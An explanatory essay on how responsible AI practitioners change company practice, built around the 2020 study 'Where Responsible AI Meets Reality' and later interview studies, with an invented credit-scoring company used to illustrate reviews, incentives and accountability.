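# "Where Responsible AI Meets Reality": how practitioners change company practice

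## The study and how to read a company with it

Responsible AI is work inside organizations to find, prevent and answer for harms from AI systems, including unfairness, opacity and lack of accountability. Its practitioners are people who do some of this work, paid or voluntary, on a company's products or services, such as an engineer who tests a hiring model for bias or a lawyer who writes the rules for reviewing one. The label is broad, and when Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of responsible AI in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, their searches covered fairness, explainability, privacy, accessibility and safety, among other topics.

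One of the earlier studies is *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2020). Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang, Henriette Cramer and Rumman Chowdhury interviewed 26 practitioners about what blocked their work, what helped it, and what they wished their companies would become. The study focuses less on algorithms than on how a company's structure and culture help or hinder the people who try to make its AI less harmful.

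### Responsible AI work in 2019

The interviews took place in late 2019, when few companies had settled who did this work or what doing it well would mean. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) had just described the people doing it at large technology companies with a base in California, based on interviews with 17 of them. They called these people "ethics owners" because companies say that someone "owns" a project when they are responsible for it across several departments. Nearly all of the interviewees said a main reason their jobs existed was outside pressure from a series of scandals, including Cambridge Analytica's part in the 2016 US election, racial bias in facial recognition, and battlefield software.

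Ethics owners did not inherit a set of practices and ways to judge them, as colleagues in charge of security or legal affairs did, and they had no clear regulation to work towards. Many struggled to say where in the hierarchy they belonged, because their work was close to that of legal, policy, content moderation, research and product design.

Corporate boards had been publishing principles by then. But a commitment to fairness leaves a product manager to decide which groups of users to compare, how big a gap between them is too big, and who may hold back a launch over it. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners at 10 major companies and found teams stuck on similar questions. The teams often struggled to anticipate which groups to worry about for a given product. Published methods for detecting bias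 typically needed demographic data on each individual, but the teams frequently had only coarser data.

Rewards were a separate obstacle. One of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees explained that tech employees are rewarded for revenue, launches and clicks. When ethics owners met, they nearly always ended up discussing how hard it was to get some measure of ethics into the annual personnel review. Researchers of the period often wrote of "decoupling", a gap between a company's stated policy and its daily practice. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern across the early literature, with individual advocates improvising and teams testing for bias after someone outside had complained.

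### How the four authors gathered their evidence

Yang and researchers from Accenture presented early results on 27 January 2020, in a tutorial that Partnership on AI announced for FAT*, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 22 June 2020 and went through three revisions, most recently on 3 March 2021. The final version appeared in April 2021 at CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work, so some people cite the paper as 2020 and others as 2021. It describes companies as they were in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

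The interviews were semi-structured, so everyone got the same questions and the interviewer could follow up on whatever seemed interesting. Most lasted between 60 and 90 minutes. An industrial-organizational psychologist and responsible AI practitioners at three organizations reviewed the questions beforehand. The 26 interviewees came from 19 organizations. Twenty-one worked in the US, two in the UK, and the rest in Australia, Denmark and Japan. Six were in product management, four in engineering and four in policy. The others worked in legal, machine learning research, AI strategy, human resources, and marketing and sales.

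Rakova and colleagues found their interviewees by snowball sampling, in which each interviewee recommends others. Interviewees had to work closely with product, policy or legal teams, produce work that directly affected machine learning products, and have some responsible AI work in their role. People in purely research roles were excluded, which matters when applying the findings to frontier AI companies. Requiring a direct effect on products probably also excluded people whose advice never reached a product, and they might have given the bleakest account.

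Only 11 interviewees let the authors record them. For the other 15, the evidence is notes that an interviewer took during the conversation, and several participants asked to check those notes before the authors used them. This evidence is thinner than that of Holstein and colleagues, who got permission to record all 29 people in their main round. The reluctance is understandable, since many of the people Holstein and colleagues approached feared that their company's name would reach the press or that they would reveal a trade secret, and often declined to be interviewed.

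The researchers analyzed the interviews using affinity diagramming. They broke the interviews into small observations, gave each one a code, and grouped the codes that seemed to belong together. They named each group for what its members shared, then combined the groups into larger ones until a handful of themes remained. They worked from the bottom up, without using a theory to set the themes in advance. The grouping still depended on judgment, and another team with the same notes could have arrived at different themes.

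The headcounts are the part of the study that people most like to quote:

- 14 of the 26 worked on responsible AI as individuals, without a team.
- 11 volunteered for it outside their official jobs.
- 15 had official roles, of whom 8 came from outside the company and 7 moved across from other positions.
- 7 had begun the work at their current employer within the past year.

The interviewees had worked at their companies for an average of five years and five months, long enough to know how decisions got made. A few described stress from the work, and some had left their organizations by the time the paper was submitted in October 2020.

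Rakova and colleagues' percentages describe only the 26 people they interviewed, so 11 out of 26 does not show that about 40% of responsible AI work in industry is unpaid. Even if the 26 had been chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three fifths. They were not chosen at random, because they came from a network of people who knew one another and cared enough to talk, and some shared an employer. Holstein and colleagues tried to get round this problem with an anonymous survey of 267 practitioners to see how common their interview themes were, though they too relied on contacts to distribute it. Rakova and colleagues ran no such check.

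The authors also worked in the field they studied. According to the tutorial's web page, *How we organize shapes the work that we do*, Rakova was a research fellow at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with technology companies among its members, and a data scientist at the consulting firm Accenture. Yang was a program lead at Partnership on AI, and Chowdhury led Accenture's responsible AI work worldwide. Cramer worked at Spotify. Their positions almost certainly gave them better access. People talked about accountability and their own career risks to interviewers who did similar work and understood what they left unsaid. An outsider would probably have learned less.

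The study contains only one side of every dispute because its recruitment criteria excluded executives and product leads who weren't involved in responsible AI. Its interviewees complained, for example, that ill-informed trade-offs dominated their companies' discussions, but some of the people excluded would presumably have called the same trade-offs sensible.

### Four questions to put to a company

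Rakova and colleagues used the themes to draw up four questions that, in their view, every organization needs processes and structures to answer. They sorted the answers into three groups. The first two come from people's experience. Prevalent practices are those the researchers heard about most often, and emerging practices came up in several interviews but less often. Aspirational practices are what people wished for when the interviewers asked them to imagine the ideal future of their work.

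| Question | Prevalent | Emerging | Aspirational |
|---|---|---|---|
| When and how do we act? | *Reactive*: only under pressure from media, regulators or other outsiders | *Proactive*: on possible problems, before anyone pushes | *Anticipatory*: with frameworks in place that foresee risks |
| How do we measure success? | *Performance trade-offs*: poorly informed arguments about what responsibility costs in performance | *Provenance*: company-wide metrics and processes for evaluating responsible AI projects | *Concrete results*: a definition of results that includes effects on society, backed by data |
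| What internal structures do we rely on? | *Lack of accountability*: unclear roles, so work falls between them | *Structural support*: new supports on top of the existing organization | *Integrated*: part of every business process that touches product teams |
| How do we resolve tensions? | *Fragmented*: individual and team incentives at odds with the company's mission | *Rigid*: incentives so inflexible that they put people off raising ethical problems | *Aligned*: by reference to the company's mission and values |

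A reader can use the table to diagnose a company by taking one question at a time and answering it from recent events. Policy documents are a poor guide because of decoupling, the gap between a company's formal policies and what it does in practice.

What set off a company's last few reviews of an AI system shows when it tends to act. The company is reactive if the trigger was a newspaper story or a regulator's letter, or if the reviews happened because somebody did them unpaid. In several of the interviewees' companies, management created a full-time team only after volunteers found possible bias in a model being prepared for release. Proactive companies had standing reviews, sometimes with support from the legal department, and some trained their staff in the risks. No interviewee described an anticipatory company that already exists. They imagined one in which technical tools check every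 model before release and customers report the risks they find to the developer.

You can see how a company defines success from the numbers people bring to a launch decision. Product teams track things like click rates and time spent. Most interviewees said they lacked metrics that measured the real effect of their own work, and some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones.

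The question about structures is who identifies a risk, who decides what to do about it and who answers for the result. An accountability structure is a standing arrangement that settles all three. Without one, a person who raises a concern about fairness tends to get the reply that one interviewee reported, "Whose job is this?"

Tensions are the hardest to observe from outside, and the best evidence is probably what happened to the last person whose concern delayed work. When incentives are fragmented, the company rewards teams for goals that conflict with what it says it values. Rigid incentives may be consistent across the company, but they make no allowance for an engineer who misses a target because they stopped to deal with an ethical problem.

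Pellworth is an invented company that sells credit-scoring software to banks. Since last spring, two paid employees and a lawyer have reviewed every new model before release. No scandal prompted these reviews, so Pellworth is proactive about when to act. In the review meetings, the product lead says that correcting a gap between age groups would sacrifice "too much accuracy", but nobody has measured how much. This is a performance trade-off of the prevalent kind. Pellworth also has a lack of accountability, because when the reviewers find a problem, the product lead and the lawyer each assume the other will decide. Its way of resolving tensions is rigid, because bonuses throughout the company depend on release dates fixed in January and aren't adjusted when a review delays a model.

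That makes two emerging answers and two prevalent ones. The three columns don't rank companies from worst to best, so these answers don't put Pellworth halfway up a maturity scale. Rakova (2021), in *Challenges for Responsible AI Practitioners and the Importance of Solidarity*, cautions that not every emerging practice leads to the future the interviewees wanted. Rigid incentives are a clear example, because they discourage people from raising the tensions that an aligned company would resolve. A company that makes its bonus scheme more rigid moves forward a column but makes its problem worse. Pellworth would do better to loosen the bonus rule and settle who decides on a reviewer's finding than to add more reviews.

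Even the better-looking emerging answers can be fragile. Rakova and colleagues found that in proactive companies, individual champions still drove much of the work through grassroots organizing and advocacy with leadership. Such a company may become reactive if one of those people resigns. For any practice in the middle column, it is worth asking whether it would continue if the person who started it left.

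The labels "prevalent" and "emerging" are also dated, since they record what was common among these interviewees in 2019. In studies since 2023, Deng and colleagues found a clear shift towards dedicated roles and standard procedures, so a company that pays for responsible AI work is no longer unusual. The complaints are less dated. More than 120 of the 161 studies, old and new, report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. The descriptions in the cells are still useful, but not as a benchmark of where the industry stands.

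The study also did not test whether the cells in the table make a difference. Rakova and colleagues recorded what practitioners perceived. They did not measure whether proactive companies released less biased models than reactive ones, or whether structural support changed any launch decisions. This weakness is common in the field. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. A manager who uses the table to decide what to change is relying on the judgment of 26 experienced practitioners about what gets in their way. That is a reasonable place to start, but it doesn't show that the change will work.

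## Winning support from leaders and product teams

Rakova and colleagues' interviewees mostly described reactive companies where nobody clearly owned responsible AI, and many said the subject could be a "taboo topic" at work. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* also reports how much people's willingness to listen depended on who raised the issue. Several practitioners thought they were heard because they were senior. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had noticed ethical problems but struggled to communicate between that team and management. Others relied on a network of colleagues who already trusted them.

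Most of these people couldn't order anyone to do anything, so they had to persuade.

### Tempered radicals

Rakova and colleagues compare responsible AI practitioners to "tempered radicals", organizational researcher Debra Meyerson's term for employees who want to change their company and also succeed in it. The idea, which she describes in *The Tempered Radicals* (2004), draws on interviews with 182 people at three companies and 56 other professionals, including doctors, bankers and a Navy admiral.

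Tempered radicals often work through small wins, which are changes too minor for anyone to fight over. One employee persuaded her company to put recycling bins under desks, then to add a bottle bank in the parking lot, then to set computers to shut down automatically. Colleagues then started to suggest changes of their own.

Meyerson recommends acting as a group when the goal is large and specific, such as a new policy or a budget. A trainee at a Swiss bank wanted an audit of its social and environmental record, but some executives already thought he was a loose cannon. He spent a year persuading the others in his training program for future leaders. When they presented the idea together, the executives approved it.

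Barbara Waugh, a manager at Hewlett-Packard, planned a sustainability conference in 1998, but the company then cancelled all conferences to save money. Some speakers came from important customers, so Waugh renamed the event a customer visit and removed the posters that called it a conference. About 150 people came. By 2004, about 500employees belonged to a sustainability network, and the company favored suppliers with good environmental practices. Meyerson's cases are successes, told largely by the people who brought them about, so you can't judge from them how often the approach fails.

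### Four moves from the interviews

Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees asked in decision meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" The question prompts people to imagine ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reporting on their own product. Later evidence supports the tactic. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 practitioners at 13 companies about what had made their employers take responsible AI more seriously, and all 16 mentioned fear of bad press. Several kept a list of other companies' public failures to use in meetings. But one participant's company was so worried about criticism that it avoided any responsible AI measure that outsiders could see.

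One of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees took screenshots of an algorithm's bad outputs and sent them to influential coworkers. Screenshots show that a problem is real without requiring an agreed measure of fairness, but they don't show how often it occurs. Three of Wang and colleagues' participants said the best pitch combined a number with a story about a user, and many found the number harder to produce.

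Other practitioners argued that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it after it has harmed people and the company's reputation. This is plausible, but Rakova and colleagues give no figures for the saving. Managers would also have to accept a delay now for a benefit that may arrive after they have changed jobs. Ten of the 16 participants in Wang and colleagues' study said that responsible AI ultimately came second to a product's usefulness and financial success.

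Practitioners sacrificed the most when they did the work first and hoped for funding. This worked for the volunteers whose bias investigations led management to create full-time teams, but they went far beyond their job descriptions and sometimes put their promotions at risk. It's a poor model, since a company that gets investigations for free has less reason to pay for them.

### Why friendly colleagues are not enough

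Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees found most of their colleagues on product teams agreeable. Engineers said they were happy to help, but the interviewees' recommendations were often not carried out.

Ali and colleagues explain this with decoupling, an idea from the sociology of organizations. The term covers the gap between policy and practice, and also cases where staff follow a policy but it has little effect on its intended result. Pellworth, the invented credit-scoring company, is an example of the second kind, because nobody has to act on what its reviewers find. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to this because its results are hard to measure.

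They identified three barriers:

- **Product launches come first.** Leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers decide how to spend the time and money available. Teams often consulted the ethics staff after they had trained a model, when a serious change would mean missing the date.
- **Ethics is hard to quantify.** One intern at a large technology company had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose more money than restricting it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Engineers who received tools for measuring fairness asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer.
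- **Reorganizations break relationships.** The same intern had three bosses in three months. Someone who depends on personal trust has to start again each time, and may repeat a project that an earlier team already tried.

Even supportive engineers face these barriers, because they usually can't move a launch date or pay to relabel a dataset. A former ethics worker said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when the team got in the way of a launch. Practitioners needed leaders to give them staff and money, require reviews early in development, and let them insist on changes before release.

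Leaders and product managers may not see a need for responsible AI work, or may not know that a team at their company does it. Ali and colleagues spoke to a director at a large technology company who had never felt a need to consult its fairness team. He said that ethical issues "rarely surface" because the company was well managed, but academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replies from acquaintances are too few to show much about the industry, but you can easily ask product managers the same question at your own company.

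### Matching the argument to the obstacle

For *RAI Advocacy* (2025), Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu asked 22 self-described advocates how they got this work done. Sixteen worked at the same large technology company as two of the authors, and only eight of the 22 had responsible AI in their job descriptions. From their accounts, the researchers identified 14 strategies for meeting five challenges. The table gives one useful strategy for each challenge.

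| Challenge | Strategy | What an advocate did |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues don't know about responsible AI | Use a format the audience already knows | Showed executives a 50-row table rating progress as crawl, walk or run, with every row at "crawl", and told them what "walk" would cost |
| They don't see how it applies to their product | Start from something they already do | Told a team that its decision not to run AI on confidential emails was already a responsible AI measure |
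| They see advocates as opponents | Drop the label and talk about the risk | Asked a team to imagine three things going wrong over the next year and how to make them less likely |
| Nobody is sure whether a product has a problem | Write something short about that product | Spent an afternoon on a one-page guide for a single team, because general guidance only led to more questions |
| Nobody is sure how to fix the problem | Take a partial fix and ask other advocates | Built a community that worked out together how to review generative AI features |

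An advocate's best first step is probably to write a page about the product. It takes an afternoon, and a sympathetic manager can bring it to meetings the advocate doesn't attend. One of Duran and colleagues' interviewees said that supporters find it hard to pass the message on without a tangible document.

Advocates at companies with a formal policy could also cite it, and one said that a team could not ship if it failed a review committee's minimum standard. Many still preferred to try something else first. Another advocate compared the policy to a hammer, which you can swing at everything or use to tap in one nail gently.

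Duran and colleagues asked advocates what they did, but didn't check whether a product changed or compare teams that heard different arguments, so they didn't measure whether any of the 14 strategies work. The strategies are best treated as advice from experienced advocates. The interviews also took place when the political climate in the United States favored responsible AI, and Duran and colleagues warn that advocacy may be different when it doesn't.

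### Colleagues who think it doesn't apply to them

Advocates naturally spend their time with people who will listen. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied people who were less receptive. The researchers spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one organization, where a governance team had written templates and coached staff in using them. The data scientists mostly ignored the templates or filled them in because they had to. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist said the project had none.

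The researchers suspected that news coverage was part of the reason. Data scientists had heard so much about race and gender bias that they assumed a project involving neither was safe. So the researchers built a tool that uses a language model to write "sticky stories", short fictional accounts of harm caused by the user's own system. The stories are meant to be surprising, concrete, severe, relevant and varied. In one, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible elevator because hardly anyone uses it, until the elevator traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

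They tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already committed to responsible AI. Each person looked for possible harms from their own project in two tasks, the first without stories. For the second, some received sticky stories and the rest received plainer ones that the model had written from a single prompt.

| | First task, no stories | Second task, with stories | New categories of harm found in second task |
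|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stories | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 0.31 |
| Sticky stories | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 1.38 |

Sticky stories roughly doubled the time participants spent on the second task, compared with the other group. The difference remained when Nahar and colleagues adjusted for how long each person had taken on the first task. The sticky-story group spent three times as long on its second task as on its first, but that exaggerates the effect because this group happened to be faster on the first task.

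More time and more categories don't necessarily make a product less harmful. Participants were also thinking aloud in front of a researcher, which probably made them more careful than usual. Only nine people answered a follow-up survey two months later. The six from the sticky-story group described changes such as stricter data checks, but people who had changed something may have been more likely to reply. The study is still better evidence than the interviews because it compares two ways of presenting the same issue to people who hadn't asked to hear about it.

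It also suggests that the ProPublica question suits some audiences better than others. Executives worry about the company's reputation, so they take another firm's scandal as a warning. A data scientist who forecasts demand for spare parts can read about a biased hiring tool and reasonably conclude that it doesn't apply to their work. A story about their own model is harder to dismiss, and writing one doesn't require special software. At Pellworth, the story might be about a widow whom the model turns down because every loan she helped repay was in her husband's name.

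### Does the business case limit the work?

Many of these tactics present responsible AI as good business. One interviewee in Ali and colleagues' study rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them "make a better product". Deng and colleagues found that, in many studies, one of practitioners' main arguments to leaders was that the company would benefit in the long term. Teams also became more willing to invest when customers showed concrete interest, which gave them a financial reason to act immediately.

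Arguments about customers work partly because they fit how people at companies already think. In the interviews for *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), many people working on AI agents answered ethical questions by referring to the law, company policy or normal business practice.

One objection to profit-driven arguments is that a company persuaded by them will do only what is profitable. Practitioners in many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed said such arguments were more likely to produce surface-level compliance than real change. A participant in Wang and colleagues' study said companies compete to look responsible without any agreed standard, so they "don't have to do much".

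The framing can also change the work's purpose. When a team wanted as much data as possible, another participant told them that a more transparent product would get users to talk more and so provide more data. This argument may well have won the team over to transparency, but it also gave them a reason to collect more from their users, which a privacy reviewer might have wanted to prevent.

Some problems have no profitable fix. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described a feature that shouldn't have used AI at all, and it's hard to present "don't build this" as a way to improve the product. The intern who had to prove that a restriction would save money had a similar problem. Once he accepted revenue as the test, he lost the argument whenever he couldn't show a saving.

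Meyerson replies that people can use the company's language without adopting its priorities. Tempered radicals learn to put their case in terms that powerful people accept, and small wins help protect them from being co-opted because each one reminds them what they care about. When Hewlett-Packard's executives decided against benefits for the partners of gay employees, Waugh collected employees' accounts of how homophobia had affected their productivity. Thirteen employees performed them as a play for managers and then for the chief executive. The play made a business case, but it also made managers listen to people they had hurt. Hewlett-Packard reversed the decision within six months.

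One of Wang and colleagues' participants admitted that "you're never going to reach the radical thing" but thought compromise was better than being ignored. Another found that appealing to people's morals often worked.

The critics are right about what happens when the responsible choice is less profitable, and Meyerson's Hewlett-Packard examples don't answer them, because a business argument was available in both cases. But a practitioner with no authority often can't get a first meeting without a business case. It makes sense to use one to get the meeting and then ask for something that doesn't depend on it, such as a rule that no model ships without a review. It also helps to decide beforehand which issues are not open to compromise, as Meyerson advises, and to argue those on their merits.

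### What it costs the people who do it

This persuasion takes time, and much of it is unpaid. The strain was audible in some of Rakova and colleagues' interviews, where people's voices changed noticeably when the conversation turned to ethical tensions or accountability. One of Duran and colleagues' advocates described planning, advocacy and being repeatedly refused resources as separate taxes on a person, and said the refusals hurt their self-esteem. Many advocates had taken up the work out of personal conviction, so they took the rejection of a proposal personally.

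The stress can be hard to escape. One of Wang and colleagues' participants said that an engineer who can't get on with a manager can usually change teams, but a company often has only one responsible AI team. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees left a company where he had started the AI ethics work himself. He had no protection, and he expected to have to become the whistleblower if a serious problem appeared close to a launch.

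The burden is heavier for people from marginalized groups. Seven of Wang and colleagues' 16 participants said the work often fell to people from these groups. A woman of color told Ali and colleagues that the work "hits differently" for people who have experienced discrimination, and that she felt she had to speak up whenever something terrible was happening. She also had to stay diplomatic with coworkers whose hostility reminded her of racist internet forums. Many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020, as proof of the risk.

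Personal experience can make an advocate more persuasive, but opponents can use it against them. One person Duran and colleagues interviewed, who grew up in East Africa, found that stories from their own life helped coworkers notice cultural gaps. Early in their career, the same person gave an executive a presentation about what customers wanted, but the executive kept treating it as an accusation of racism and rejected the whole premise.

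Some advocates cope by working mainly with people who already care. This is a reasonable way to avoid burnout, but it misses the teams least likely to look for problems themselves. Having a group to work with helps more, and Meyerson's first advice to new tempered radicals is to find others who share their concerns.

It also helps to find out early whether leaders mean what they say, before spending years on a company that won't move. One way is to ask for something small that has a price, such as a two-week delay or the money to relabel one dataset. Other signs that support is only verbal are:

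- Leaders praise the work in speeches, but it appears in none of their own goals.
- Practitioners have to ask each product team to pay for tests out of its project budget.
- Teams ask for a review after they have trained the model and announced the launch date.
- Reviewers can make recommendations, but no executive has ever held back a launch because of one.
- Product managers don't know that the responsible AI team exists.
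- A senior manager says that ethical problems never come up.

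## Building incentives and accountability that last

A leader who supports responsible AI can change jobs. If a practitioner got staff and early reviews because one vice president believed in the work, a successor can withdraw both.

Support for responsible AI work can also fade even if nobody leaves. Many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had to do this work on top of their own jobs, redesign the processes around it, and get colleagues to adopt the new processes. Someone with that much to do will eventually drop the work their manager gives them no credit for.

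### Changing what people are paid for

The interviewees' employers most commonly judged them on work that generated revenue. Practitioners in product teams had to describe their results in terms of clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave), even when those numbers had little to do with their work. One said that many volunteers had trouble fitting responsible AI work into their performance evaluations. Short development schedules made this worse, because teams preferred goals they could measure quickly.

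The problem persisted after the 2019 interviews. *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, draws on interviews with more than 20 executives, ethics officers and AI leaders. It quotes one practitioner as saying, "We're rewarded for shipping the model."

A few of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that rewarded staff for teaching coworkers about responsible AI or taking risks for the public good. They wanted responsible AI to be among product teams' key performance indicators, the handful of numbers by which a company judges a team. They also wanted performance reviews to count qualitative work.

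Some companies have since tried this, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A Nordic energy company added "impact awareness" to performance reviews for its data scientists, who got credit for working on fairness audits or raising ethical trade-offs. Its vice president of data said the aim was to signal what the company values, not to dock points. That signal probably won't persuade an engineer to miss a deadline that affects their bonus. A European telecommunications firm created an award for teams that made hard ethical decisions, such as shelving a promising model. The article gives no evidence that either company's models improved.

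Some of the 2019 interviewees warned that measuring the wrong thing can be worse than measuring nothing. A team that passes a bad test can wrongly believe it has checked and stop looking for problems. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair. They also report that some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance indicators. This motivates employees to document their work, but it could also reward them for thoroughly describing a harmful model. As a safeguard, the 2019 interviewees suggested having outside experts help set the benchmarks before release and monitor the product afterwards.

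New processes also fail when the old incentives stay in place. If a company introduces reviews but doesn't change anyone's targets, each problem an engineer reports adds work and delay that make those targets harder to meet. People learn to ask for reviews late or to look less carefully for problems. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees also described companies that rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not a product needed them, so an engineer gained nothing by proposing a simpler model or no model at all.

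### Giving each problem an owner

The interviewees named several structures that helped. Some had a recognized way to escalate problems to management. Others had internal review boards, or processes that held teams to their promises. Most interviewees wanted companies to require a responsible AI review before releasing any new feature.

The simplest of these changes is to make one person responsible. Several companies in the MIT Sloan interviews appoint a responsible AI lead for each high-impact project, and the head of AI governance at a financial firm explained why: "If it's everyone's job, it's no one's job." But the lead also needs the authority to act. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster (2025) reviewed the literature and identified "power to act" as one of four common barriers. Ruster also found that technical approaches don't address the full range of barriers.

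Deng and colleagues found that review boards remain rare, and that existing boards often have no clear power, budget or place in the development process. A required step is harder to ignore. One health care analytics company added an ethics checklist to the software process that moves a model into production, so nobody has to remember to ask for it.

Embedding responsible AI staff in product groups is a more ambiguous change. Staff who sit with the engineers hear about problems while they are still easy to fix. But companies have also used the idea to explain why they closed a central team. Bove (2023) reports in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* that Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team, which had advised product teams, and moved some members to product teams while laying off others. Microsoft kept a separate office that sets policy and said hundreds of its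 employees worked on AI ethics. Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022 and said most members had moved to product teams.

An embedded reviewer may report to the manager whose launch they need to delay. A sensible compromise is to seat reviewers with the product team but have someone outside it decide their pay and promotion.

### A pre-release review at Pellworth

The table shows how Pellworth, the invented credit-scoring company, could redesign its review so that somebody has to act on the findings.

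| | Current review | Redesigned review |
|---|---|---|
| Who triggers it? | The product team, once the model is finished | The engineer who starts work on a model; the release software rejects any model without a completed review |
| What does it measure? | The gap between age groups, but not the cost of closing it | The share of good borrowers refused in each age group, and the accuracy lost by narrowing the gap |
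| Who owns the result? | The product lead and the lawyer each assume the other does | The product lead, who has ten days to fix the problem or appeal |
| Who can overrule it? | Nobody has decided | The chief risk officer, in writing, with a copy to the board |

Pellworth tests its next model on 10,000 past borrowers. Among those who repaid their loans, the model would have refused 18% of the under-30s but only 7% of the older borrowers. The model fails because this gap of 11 percentage points exceeds the company's agreed maximum of 5. Engineers find that retraining it would take three weeks, narrow the gap to 4 points and lower overall accuracy from 91% to 90.4%. The product lead used to say that a correction would sacrifice "too much accuracy", but now everyone can see that the loss would be 0.6 points.

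This test includes only people the banks lent money to. If the banks used to turn down most young applicants, the records can't show how the model would treat similar applicants. Pellworth also depends on its customers for the records. Deng and colleagues note that a company checking a system for bias may need sensitive data that another company holds. Pellworth should write access to that data into its contracts.

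Changing one cell of the table would let the head of product overrule the review. She gets a $40,000 bonus if the model is released by 1 June, and the review result reaches her on 20 May. Waiting would cost her the bonus. Releasing the model probably won't hurt her, since refused applicants rarely learn why and will complain to their bank. She approves an exception and promises to correct the gap in the next version. Pellworth has run the review, measured the gap and recorded a decision, but it releases the same model it would have released without the review.

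She could do this honestly, just by finding the case for waiting a little less convincing than she otherwise would. Pellworth can give the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date, such as the chief risk officer, or move the bonus date whenever a model fails its review. It should probably do both, because a chief risk officer who delays a launch will still face pressure from everyone whose bonus is at stake.

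Meta has moved in the opposite direction. Its risk assessors used to have to approve product updates before they reached billions of users. According to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, a 2025 report, product teams now make their own judgments about risk, and human review is no longer the default. Meta evaluates those teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't evaluate them mainly on privacy.

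### Who should be able to say no?

After the interviews, Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine learning conference for people from industry, academia, government and civil society. They presented their early findings, then divided participants into 13 groups of four to six people. Each group received a description of an imaginary AI company with the usual problems and worked out on a whiteboard which practices could help it and how those practices might reinforce one another. Four recommendations came out of the exercise:

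- **Create veto power at several levels.** Before asking how to make a system fair, a company should ask whether to build it at all. If the answer is no, work must stop, and no other consideration can override the decision.
- **Combine internal and external pressure.** Insiders have more information, while outsiders can speak more freely and build coalitions.
- **Open channels of communication.** These should connect employees with leaders, leaders with the board, and the company with the people its products affect. One group proposed a regular town hall on the company's values.
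- **Plan for how the measures depend on each other.** Employees won't speak candidly at a town hall, for example, if the company can punish them for it.

The participants were highly self-selected and had just heard the researchers' account of the problem. Their recommendations are therefore ideas to try, as Rakova also presents them, and not independent confirmation of the interviews.

The veto, or the power to stop a system, is the boldest idea and the least worked out. The groups wanted oversight committees, investors and board members to have it, as well as individual employees, who would get it through whistleblower protections. But protecting employees from punishment for reporting a system doesn't give them the power to stop it.

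Several absolute vetoes would also block some harmless products. Suppose five bodies can each stop a release, and each wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they stop about 23%. A company that loses nearly a quarter of its harmless products will soon look for a way around the vetoes. It would probably do better to give one committee a real veto over a short list of serious harms, and let other people refer cases to it. The chief risk officer could still handle Pellworth's age gap, while a model that infers applicants' religion might go to the committee.

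### More formal, but still a low priority

Companies have adopted many of the structures that the 2019 interviewees wanted. In the more recent studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many practitioners described established procedures for testing fairness, and some companies had mandatory checklists, internal audits and cross-functional oversight boards. Attitudes seem to have changed too. Vaast, whose work Deng and colleagues reviewed, interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and the interviewees saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. These were not the 26 people in Rakova and colleagues' study.

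Yet the complaint that responsible AI is a low priority persists, appearing in more than 120 of the 161 studies. Some practitioners said they had time for only surface-level bias checks. Startups struggle even more because they are trying to survive.

Both findings can be true, because a company can hire its first responsible AI team and still give it too few people to examine most products. The count of 120 covers studies from the whole period, so it doesn't rule out improvement during that time. It may also partly reflect that people who do this work are more likely than their bosses to think it deserves more money.

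It is harder to say whether the new structures make products less harmful, because almost none of the studies included a controlled experiment. If companies with review boards release fairer models, the boards may be the reason, or those companies may have cared more to begin with. A large company could find out by requiring reviews in half of its product groups, chosen at random, and having outsiders test every group's models a year later. Until someone does this, the case for any particular structure rests mostly on experience and common sense.

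### When following the rules changes nothing

The exception at Pellworth would be an example of symbolic compliance, which means adopting policies, documents or reviews that satisfy a rule without materially changing what the company does. Deng and colleagues see signs that this is already happening in responsible AI. Practitioners in several studies feared that their processes were turning into box-ticking because they had too little time to carry them out properly.

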